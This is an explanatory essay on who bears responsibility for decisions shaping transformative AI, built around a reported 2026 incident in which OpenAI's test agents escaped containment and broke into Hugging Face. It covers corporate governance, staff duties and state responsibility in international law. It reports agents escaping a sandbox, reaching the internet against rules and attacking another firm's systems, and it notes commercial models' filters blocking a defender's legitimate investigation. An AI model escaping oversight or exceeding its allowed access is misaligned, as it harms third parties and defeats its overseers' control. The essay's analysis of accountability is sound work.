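# Who Is Collectively Responsible for Decisions That Shape Transformative AI

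## What is being decided, and what it means to be responsible

Collective responsibility for transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in ethics, law and public policy. It concerns a small number of decisions about AI that a few companies and governments make and nearly everyone else has to live with. *Transformative AI* means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition covers any AI with an effect that large, however it works and whether the effect is good or bad. It includes AI that rebuilds medicine and the power grid for the better, as well as AI that kills a great many people. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make some of the decisions. Governments, chip makers, electricity suppliers and the organisations that buy the finished product make others. Philosophers and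 lawyers disagree about which of these parties is responsible, partly because they use "responsible" to mean several different things.

An incident in the summer of 2026 involved a frontier developer, a company harmed by the developer's choices, and lawmakers who had already decided what to require of both. It did not change society on the scale of the definition, but it is small enough to examine one decision at a time.

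### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as *agents*, meaning AI systems that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one. During the test the agents escaped the environment OpenAI had built to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, described the immediate consequences as limited but added that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

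OpenAI alone decided to run the test and to use models without their usual restraints. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it leaves off the filters in customers' versions to measure the most that a model can do. That is a legitimate reason, because a company that tests only restrained models does not learn what happens once somebody removes the restraints. The decision to carry on after the first warnings is harder to defend. According to OpenAI's longer account from late August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen signs in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a security alert on 5 July did not grasp this. The security team fixed the faults it could see, and OpenAI restarted the tests. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure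 Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) read the same disclosures as a record of management decisions. They also cite an alert on 27 June, after which staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and they count 64 days from the first sighting to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last version of a model still running.

OpenAI also decided how to contain the agents. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside body had set a standard for OpenAI to meet, and Booth found no law on the security of models that a company runs only internally. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited the kind of systems that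 nuclear power plants use. She told Booth that technology companies have a very different idea of what counts as safe.

Hugging Face was responsible for securing the target. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that it had closed weaknesses in its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and called in law enforcement, and it apologised to users for the disruption. It also described how its investigation depended on other companies' choices. The safety filters on the commercial AI models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters (the *weights*) so that anyone can run it.

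Lawmakers had decided whether anyone must tell the public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Booth reported that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, says that the legislature's version would have required disclosure and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that his company had to report the attack to the authorities. If Booth and Delangue are both right, Hugging Face had a duty to report the break-in but OpenAI, whose models carried it out, did not. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned more generally that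 developers may not report the incidents they identify.

Answering for these decisions took longer than making them. Fortune (2026) reported in the first week that a spokesperson had promised a review under OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, while Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. By late August, OpenAI had written that the incident "should never have occurred". Senators of both parties demanded information in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026), and several American authorities opened inquiries. One of the senators, Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

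OpenAI was not the only company to have such an incident. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an OECD summary labelled as AI-generated, attributes similar incidents to models from Anthropic and Meta, and the German broadcaster DW mentions another at Moonshot AI.

### The larger decisions and who holds them

A single company could have called off the July test, but most decisions that would bring about transformative AI, or hold it back, belong to more than one party.

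| Decision | Who makes it | Who else can block or shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | The frontier developer's executives and board | Investors, suppliers of chips and computing power, governments |
| Releasing the model to customers | The developer | Governments that review models before release |
| Publishing the model's weights | The developer | Governments beforehand; almost nobody afterwards |
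| Building data centres and their power supply | Technology companies, their financiers and electricity suppliers | Local and national authorities, voters |
| Exporting advanced chips | Chip makers, within limits that their governments set | Resellers and data-centre operators along the supply chain |
| Buying AI and coming to rely on it | Businesses, public bodies and individuals | Regulators of the buyer's own industry |
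| Passing laws on AI, or refusing to | Legislatures and heads of government | Courts, voters, lobbyists |

Developers have more control over training than over any other decision. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, and it described both as its own steps. Outsiders have slightly more say over release. The presenter of the CBS News interview described an American policy under which the government can review a model for 30 days before it goes on sale. Such a review would not have caught the July test, since the main model involved was never meant for sale.

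Publishing weights differs from an ordinary release because the developer cannot reverse it. Delangue wants more open-weight releases, arguing that defenders need models they can run and adapt themselves, and the investigation by his company, Hugging Face, is fair evidence for this. But publishing weights also hands later decisions about the model to everyone who downloads them, and before Hugging Face knew who the intruder was, it thought the attack might have come from an unrestricted open-weight model.

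Chip exports show how several parties who share responsibility can each point to the next. On 3 December 2026 the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, about chips that had reached China in breach of American export rules. WSVN's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling* reports that Huang insisted Nvidia had obeyed every export law and placed the problem with "our customers' customers' customer". Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as telling the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. Senator Dave McCormick, who had asked who was behind Nvidia's fast growth in Singapore, wanted to know whether Huang had even tried. McCormick's question is the better one to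 press, because even if Huang is right that Nvidia could not have stopped the smuggling by itself, whether it did its own part remains an open question. The senators also looked to the government, approving a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, in case he failed to appear on 17 December, according to Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*.

The lower rows of the table involve ordinary people. Data centres became a contested issue in the 2026 American midterm elections, and Daily Sabah notes that some politicians reversed their position on them. Reliance grows with less public attention. Nguyen and colleagues cite figures of more than 18 million developers and hundreds of thousands of companies using Hugging Face, and presumably few of them thought of signing up as a decision about AI safety.

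Refusing to legislate belongs on the list because it leaves power with whoever already holds it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to shut them down. If Congress lets such a bill lapse, developers will still decide for themselves whether to keep an off switch.

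### Five senses of "responsible"

To be *causally* responsible for an outcome is to have helped bring it about, by acting or by failing to act. This definition is broad enough to include OpenAI's choices, the weaknesses that Hugging Face later repaired, and the agents, all of which helped bring about the July break-in. Causal responsibility carries no judgment, which is why people can say that a storm was responsible for a flood.

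*Backward-looking responsibility* means being open to blame or praise for what has already happened. Philosophers usually require that the actor had some control over what it did and knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Few commentators on the July incident blamed only the agents. Delangue compared them to a dishwasher, which runs by itself but floods the kitchen if its owner uses the wrong product, and he attributed the incident to engineers' mistakes. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, complained to Straight Arrow that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. Nguyen and colleagues go further and treat everything a model does as the result of human decisions. That seems too strong as a claim about causes, since OpenAI is probably right that no human directed the attack. But people can still deserve blame for what they did not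 direct if they could have prevented it and had been warned, and OpenAI itself says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one caused it. Even the injured party can have this duty. Once Hugging Face found the intruders, it had a duty to its users to shut them out and tell people to replace their access credentials. Nobody else could have done that. Similarly, a legislature that did nothing to cause the break-in may still have a duty to make the next one less likely.

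*Legal liability* means that a court can make the actor pay or impose some other penalty. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil imagines that a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee with perfect care, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. American law does not treat an AI agent as an employee or as a person with legal duties, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent and that their negligence caused the damage. Weil, a law professor, thought this might be quite difficult, since it was not clear that relaxing the safeguards was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew. He was writing in July, before OpenAI published its account of the warnings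 in May and the restarted tests, which would give a plaintiff more evidence. Even so, a company can be liable for damage done by an employee but not for the same damage done by an AI agent.

*Accountability* is having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. OpenAI explained a good deal to people who lacked that power. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident, but neither could fine the company or stop a test. Nguyen and colleagues quote METR's acknowledgement that the resulting report did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Delangue asked for the complete record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI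 $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. A Senate committee, by contrast, can compel witnesses to appear.

Outsiders who want an explanation also depend on insiders willing to give one. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. They say the company punished them for speaking up or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts, and the public evidence does not settle which is true. The three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. If they are right, accountability suffers regardless of why they were dismissed.

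### Three kinds of group

"OpenAI decided" is shorthand for what many people did, and whether the shorthand is fair depends on how those people are organised. A *group agent* is an organisation whose procedures let it form judgments and act on them as one body, such as a state or a company with a board, committees and a chain of command. A group agent can still work badly. In May, one OpenAI team had seen something that the people handling the July alert needed to know, but the company failed to connect the two. Because a group agent has procedures, it can respond to such a failure by changing them, which was part of OpenAI's remedy. The company promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the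 alarm is false.

The engineers at rival AI companies are an *unorganised group*, meaning people who could act together but have no procedure for deciding to. KJZZ reports that in July more than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Signing the letter was a joint act, but the signatories had no body that could decide on behalf of them all to stop work.

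The people who paid for an AI subscription last month are a *mere sum of individuals*. Their payments together help finance the next model, but most of them will never hear of one another, and they are a group only in the sense that someone could count them. If subscribers organised a boycott or engineers founded a union, they would come closer to being a group agent. The distinction matters because it makes little sense to tell people they must act together when they have no means of doing so, though they may have a duty to create the means. It is also disputed whether even a well-organised group can deserve blame in addition to any blame its members deserve.

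The main views on responsibility for AI differ over who holds it and what the word means. Those who hold developers responsible argue that the companies choose to create the risk and know more about it than anyone else. Those who hold states responsible answer that only governments have the authority to protect everybody, and that governments owe their people this protection whoever creates the danger. Those who think citizens and users share the responsibility argue that everyone who takes part in the system through their work, purchases or votes has a duty to help change it. Care ethicists start from the fact that people depend on one another, and ask who does the work of meeting the needs that AI affects. Sceptics suspect that with so many people each contributing so little, nobody will meet the conditions for blame.

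## The view that those who build AI are responsible

The case for holding frontier developers responsible rests on four claims: they control the design of the models, they know more about the risks than anyone else, they profit from taking those risks, and they chose the work after warning in public that it could end in catastrophe. Each claim would be weak on its own, since people can control something without knowing it is dangerous, or know of a danger they have no part in. If all four are true, developers are knowingly putting other people at risk for gain, and most people would expect a company that does this to answer for what happens.

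### Control, knowledge, profit and warning

A developer chooses the data a model learns from, the behaviour that training rewards, the tests the model has to pass and what it can access while it runs. These choices do not necessarily give the developer control over what the model then does. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported. This casts doubt on Anthropic's control over future models but strengthens the case that it is responsible for them, just as people who light a bonfire in a high wind can be blamed for lighting it because they cannot control where the sparks go. The claim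 that a developer controls a model is weaker once the model has left the company. If a hospital connects a model to its prescription system without testing it, the hospital made that choice, even if the developer encouraged it.

Developers also see evidence that nobody else has, such as failed tests and the behaviour of models they have not released. This matters because ethics and law usually treat a *reckless* actor, who knows of an unjustified risk and goes ahead, more harshly than a *negligent* one, who did not know but should have. The July break-in has elements of both, since one team at OpenAI knew of the early signs and the leaders who handled the later alert did not. Outsiders can rarely tell which applies, because they depend on the company's own account of what it could have foreseen. If ignorance were always an excuse, companies would have a reason not to look for risks, so their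 duty has to include a reasonable effort to find out. Even so, a developer that knows the most about a model may know rather little about its effects, and it has no special insight into how schools or courts will change when everyone in them uses its product.

The profits are easy to document. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of roughly 241 to 245 million shares for each of its seven co-founders. It is less clear what profit adds to the argument. A charity that ran the same tests with the same safeguards would be just as much at fault for a break-in, and customers also gain from AI. But profit does rule out the defence that the company could not afford better precautions. *Anthropic Files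 Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the share sale documents, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the sale.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as International Business Times reported. Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, though he added that current models do not pose that kind of threat. After such statements, developers cannot claim that they were unaware of the risk, but they can still argue that taking it is justified. A surgeon who performs a potentially fatal operation has done nothing wrong if the patient knew the risk and agreed to it, and the operation was worth it. Nobody has asked most of the people whom AI may put at risk for their consent, so the companies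 have to argue that the benefits are large enough anyway or, as Coxon says people at Anthropic believe, that no one else would act responsibly.

Some developers have made promises as well as warnings, and a promise creates its own duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, committed the company to pausing development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, until Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of trading on its reputation for safety while stepping back from earlier commitments. According to Mint, the signatories include two Nobel laureates and a co-founder of Hugging Face. A company may openly withdraw a voluntary promise, but it can then no longer take credit for that promise, and people who joined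 Anthropic or invested in it because of the promise have a fair complaint.

### Who inside a company can stop a model

Only some people in a company could have prevented a given decision. In an American corporation, the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who manages everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as the default that Anthropic's own arrangements modify. A chief executive can therefore stop a training run or a release, and the board can order the chief executive to do so or appoint someone who will.

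Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose along with the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, says its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore halt a model even if shareholders lose money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that Anthropic had warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities because of this duty, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty might lead some investors to discount the shares. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets shareholders with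 a large enough holding sue if directors fail to balance these interests, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, even if the company's conduct affects them.

Anthropic also has a *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive or call off a training run. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven board seats in early October, shortly before the share sale. Four belonged to the Trust, but one of those was vacant. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a representative of investors. Dario Amodei could break ties, so if those three had voted to continue a training run, the Trust's three directors could not have stopped it until the Trust filled its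 vacant seat.

Others can overrule the Trust, though outsiders cannot see exactly how. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the Trust, explains in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of shareholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Mowshowitz takes the 2026 prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trust agreement was not public in October, according to loops.

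Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the Trust's chair comes from global health, and that the board's safety and risk committee consists of a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official. Experience with medicines may help them judge evidence about safety, but they will still depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them what a model can do.

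A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025. Under the same terms, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures during development and halt a release. But its express power to halt applies to releases, so it would not obviously have covered the July test, whose main model OpenAI never meant to sell. These terms may not last. One observer told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should its structure hinder a share sale. OpenAI would need the attorneys general to consent, which gives two public officials a power over the company that no official has over Anthropic's Trust.

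Investors have less formal power than one might expect given how much they invest. Anthropic's public shareholders hold 49.9% of the votes on general matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explained that an entity belonging to the seven co-founders casts the other 50.1%, and that any four of them decide how it votes. Most of the shares held by Anthropic's strategic business partners carry no vote.

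Chip makers and cloud companies have a different kind of leverage, because they can refuse to sell the computing power that a training run needs. They also have strong reasons to sell it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Such commitments also make it harder for Anthropic to stop, because it needs revenue from future models to pay for them. Executives who sign these contracts are partly responsible for the pressure they will later be under.

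### What individual staff owe

Most people who build the models, and most who study their safety, cannot stop anything by themselves. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts, but this emergency power does not extend to deciding whether the company should build a model at all.

According to one argument, researchers have duties because of their expertise. People have a forward-looking responsibility for an outcome if they are able to affect it, are well placed to do so and have real influence over it. AI researchers meet these conditions better than almost anyone outside their companies. They should therefore make a reasonable effort to foresee the harm their work may do, even when no manager has asked them to. This includes harm from systems that work as intended, such as a recommendation algorithm that keeps people watching by showing them only what they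 already believe.

One programmer may see only a small piece of a system. Researchers who pool their knowledge can foresee much more, so part of the responsibility falls on the profession as a whole. But the ability to steer a technology does not give experts the right to decide alone which values it should serve. They owe the public their knowledge and warnings, and other people must have a say in how to respond.

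The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intend to do their part in a collective act are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. He calls this a *participatory intention*. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, but Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intended to do his part in the raid. A researcher who prepares a training run alongside hundreds of colleagues has the same kind of intention, so Kutz's argument would apply to her even if the project would go ahead without her.

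Kutz's principle applies only if the group is doing something wrong. Training a model usually harms nobody at the time, so a critic has to show that running the risk is itself wrong. The principle may also cover too many people, including the cook in the company canteen. Kutz can answer that what others may demand of a participant depends on her role and on how close she stands to the harm. The victims of a disaster could expect compensation from the company and an apology from the executive who approved the run. They might expect a junior engineer only to face up to what she was part of. It is less clear whether the principle covers a chip maker that sells to every buyer, since it knows what its customers are doing but may not intend to join in.

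Jacob Coxon described his own position in similar terms. He worked on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. He raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He announced his resignation on 8 September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners later.

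Both arguments count against an engineer who stays and keeps quiet about such worries, because she has influence she does not use and she continues to take part.

An engineer who objects from inside does use her influence, and she may achieve more than anyone outside because she sees the evidence first. Hubinger spoke publicly while keeping his job. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his colleague Samuel Marks, who works on the oversight of AI systems, did the same when he recommended Coxon's posts in a personal capacity. On Kutz's principle, both remain participants. That does not mean they ought to leave, because a person can be answerable for a joint project and still have a good reason to take part, for example that her research makes the next model safer. That reason gets weaker the longer the company carries on unchanged.

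Resigning ends an engineer's participation but does not undo her earlier work. Coxon kept the OpenAI shares he had earned. In November he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later, after people ridiculed him online, he committed to donating their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). An engineer who resigns also loses access to evidence, but Coxon gained an audience. His announcement was viewed more than 115 million times, and he was asked to testify before the New York City Council. On the argument from expertise, speaking out did more to meet his duty than leaving did, because an expert who resigns in silence gives up her influence without using it.

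The law protects some of these people better than others. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably fall outside that group. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn are more likely to belong to it, but one of their disputes with the company concerns work with outside researchers, whom the law does not list as recipients of protected reports. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI* (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026) describes a New York City proposal to give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the resulting fines. That would not have helped Coxon either, because he was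 objecting to conduct that was largely legal.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics think developers' warnings about AI help the developers escape responsibility. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame until nobody has to answer for it. Houser argues that discussing what AI might one day decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do with it now. For example, OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but Houser would rather ask why the company had switched the safeguards off. Houser grants that the attack showed the technology to be dangerous, and that the alarm has made more lawmakers take regulation seriously, but also suggests a financial motive for the warnings, since awe attracts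 funding and a slowdown could give some companies time to raise their revenue before selling shares.

Coxon denied that the fears he reported were a marketing stunt, and he is easier to believe because he had given up his Anthropic shares. Amodei came closest to giving a company's reply when he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic. These included support for SB 53, a delay to its Mythos model, strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the disadvantages were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases. He also found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly and played the danger down. This also counts against Houser's suspicion about motives, because it would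 be odd if fear were Anthropic's main way of attracting investors.

Sincere warnings can still distract people, however, and so can reassurances. Calvin criticises a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude, its AI model, broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. The company had emphasised a human mistake, much as Houser wants companies to do, and Calvin still counted the letter against it. Anthropic would be responsible under either explanation, because its own people trained the model and set up the tests.

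To assign responsibility, outsiders need a record of who decided what and what they knew at the time. OpenAI supplied part of such a record in August, in the same account where it called the break-in a "warning shot".

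## The view that states are responsible

OpenAI decided for itself how much of that record to publish. A government could have ordered it to hand over the rest and required every other developer in its territory to keep a similar record. People who hold states responsible for AI start from powers like these. A state taxes the people it governs and forbids them to enforce the law themselves. In return, it owes them protection from dangers they cannot deal with alone, whether from a flood, a foreign army or a company's software.

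### What only a state can do

A developer that slows down on its own may lose customers to a rival that does not. A legislature can slow down every developer in the country at once, so none gains an advantage over the others. Developers could not easily do this themselves, because an agreement between rivals to slow down might break competition law, and any of them could withdraw.

Democratic governments can also claim a mandate. Voters choose a legislature and can vote it out, but the public did not choose the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to decide how much risk everyone should live with. The mandate is weak because few people vote on AI policy alone, and voters may share responsibility for what their government does with that mandate. The mandate also comes only from people who can vote in that country, which is a problem when a model can reach computers anywhere.

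The philosopher Robert Goodin offers a different reason for holding states responsible. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that special duties arise in relationships where one side is especially vulnerable to what the other does. People often explain these duties by promises, so that a doctor must look after her patients because she agreed to. Goodin thinks promises explain too few of them, since no child ever made a contract with its parents. On his view, the duty to protect people falls on whoever they depend on most, and it grows with their dependence. If people depend on a group, its members must organise themselves to provide the protection and then do their share.

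Goodin was not writing about AI, but a nurse in Melbourne, for example, is vulnerable in his sense. She cannot inspect a model or switch off a data centre, so she depends on the developer not to run a dangerous test and on governments to stop the developer if it tries. Goodin's argument therefore gives duties to both developers and states. The developer has the heavier duty for any one test because it is closest to the danger. But no developer controls how fast the whole industry moves, so people depend mainly on governments to protect them from the risks of that pace.

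People may even depend on a foreign government for protection. In a 1988 article, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin argues that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that making each state responsible for its own people is a way of dividing the work. Hospitals similarly assign patients to particular doctors, but if one doctor cannot treat a patient, the others must step in. Goodin concludes that states must likewise step in for refugees, whom no state protects. By this reasoning, if Australia cannot protect Australians from a model that a Californian company controls, part of the duty passes to the United States.

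### When a state answers for a private company

International lawyers start with the narrower question of whether the state itself did the harmful thing. The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the United Nations General Assembly elects to set out and develop international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct that breaks one of its obligations under international law and is *attributable* to it, meaning that the conduct counts as the state's own.

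A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own. It does count if the law has given the company governmental powers, such as guarding prisoners, and the company was using them. It also counts if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

A state is not responsible for a group's conduct just because it financed the group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The Court held the United States responsible for its own acts but not for the rebels' abuses, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, by the Indian law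 firm King Stubb & Kasiva, applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that a state may finance or benefit from a harmful operation and still avoid responsibility.

But a state can also be responsible for failing to act. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, since Iran knew of the danger and had the means to respond. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure, the militants' conduct also counted as Iran's. No state has endorsed a frontier developer's conduct in this way, so for AI the argument is mostly about failures to act.

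### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The best-known early case about a state's failure to prevent harm from its territory concerned a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the American border. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury in another. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled against Albania after British warships hit mines in its waters. The judges did not establish who had laid the mines, but they concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

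*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), takes two conditions from the Albanian case. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it. The presence of the source of the harm on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew.

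A state that meets these conditions must act with *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable measures against serious harm, including harm by private actors. The duty is one of conduct rather than result, so a government that inspects a dam properly has met it even if the dam bursts. Never inspecting the dam breaches the duty even if the dam holds, though neighbouring states may then have no damage to claim for.

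The International Law Commission applied this idea to dangerous but lawful activities in a second set of articles, also completed in 2001. According to a United Nations introduction to these articles, they were needed because rules about wrongful acts do not cover someone who acts lawfully and carefully but still causes harm. Training a powerful model is legal, so it fits more naturally under the second set. However, these articles cover only harm from an activity's *physical* consequences, so they could apply to an AI system that disables a power station but probably not to one that copies files.

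In July 2025 the ICJ gave its opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Such opinions do not bind anyone, but governments and other courts take them seriously. According to the text published by the United Nations, the Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers global environmental risks, rejecting some governments' argument that it applies only when pollution passes directly from one country to another. States must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm, but they do not have to succeed. The Court expects more of states with greater capacity to act. All states must take appropriate measures, with precautions if necessary, pay attention to scientific evidence, assess risks, notify and consult other states where appropriate, and enforce their own rules with some vigilance.

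Two other parts of the opinion seem relevant to AI. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) quotes the Court's finding that the duty applies even though the causes of climate change are "diffuse and multifaceted". A state therefore cannot escape the duty by pointing out that many others contributed. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, not only to a neighbour they have injured.

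The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", but its reasoning does not easily apply to AI. The Court relied on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had put the risk beyond dispute. Experts have no comparable agreement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A government could therefore accept that it has a duty of due diligence over AI and still deny that the duty is stringent.

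Lawyers who apply these rules to AI have mostly been cautious. The rules are easiest to apply to ordinary environmental harms, which have little to do with what models do. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines the carbon emissions and water use of 247 projects. For cyber operations that use AI, International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) emphasises foreseeability. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the connection between them must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have focused much more on preventing harm from AI than on who should compensate the victims, especially when the harm crosses borders.

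Human rights law offers another basis for holding states responsible. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a 2026 report by the UN human rights office that applies states' human rights duties to AI from design to everyday use. States owe these duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, which limits what an Australian could demand of the United States.

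The International Law Commission has taken up due diligence as a separate topic. Ridings (2025), who is leading the work, described the topic as challenging in *Due Diligence in International Law*. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, sees why environmental law is an attractive model, since its procedures are the most detailed. But he warns that lawyers may have to distort some of its rules to fit other fields. He also wants the Commission to examine when a state *ought* to have known of a risk, and suggests that governments can be expected to know more as technology improves. That question matters a great deal for AI because most of the evidence of risk is inside private companies.

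### The Medicare portal

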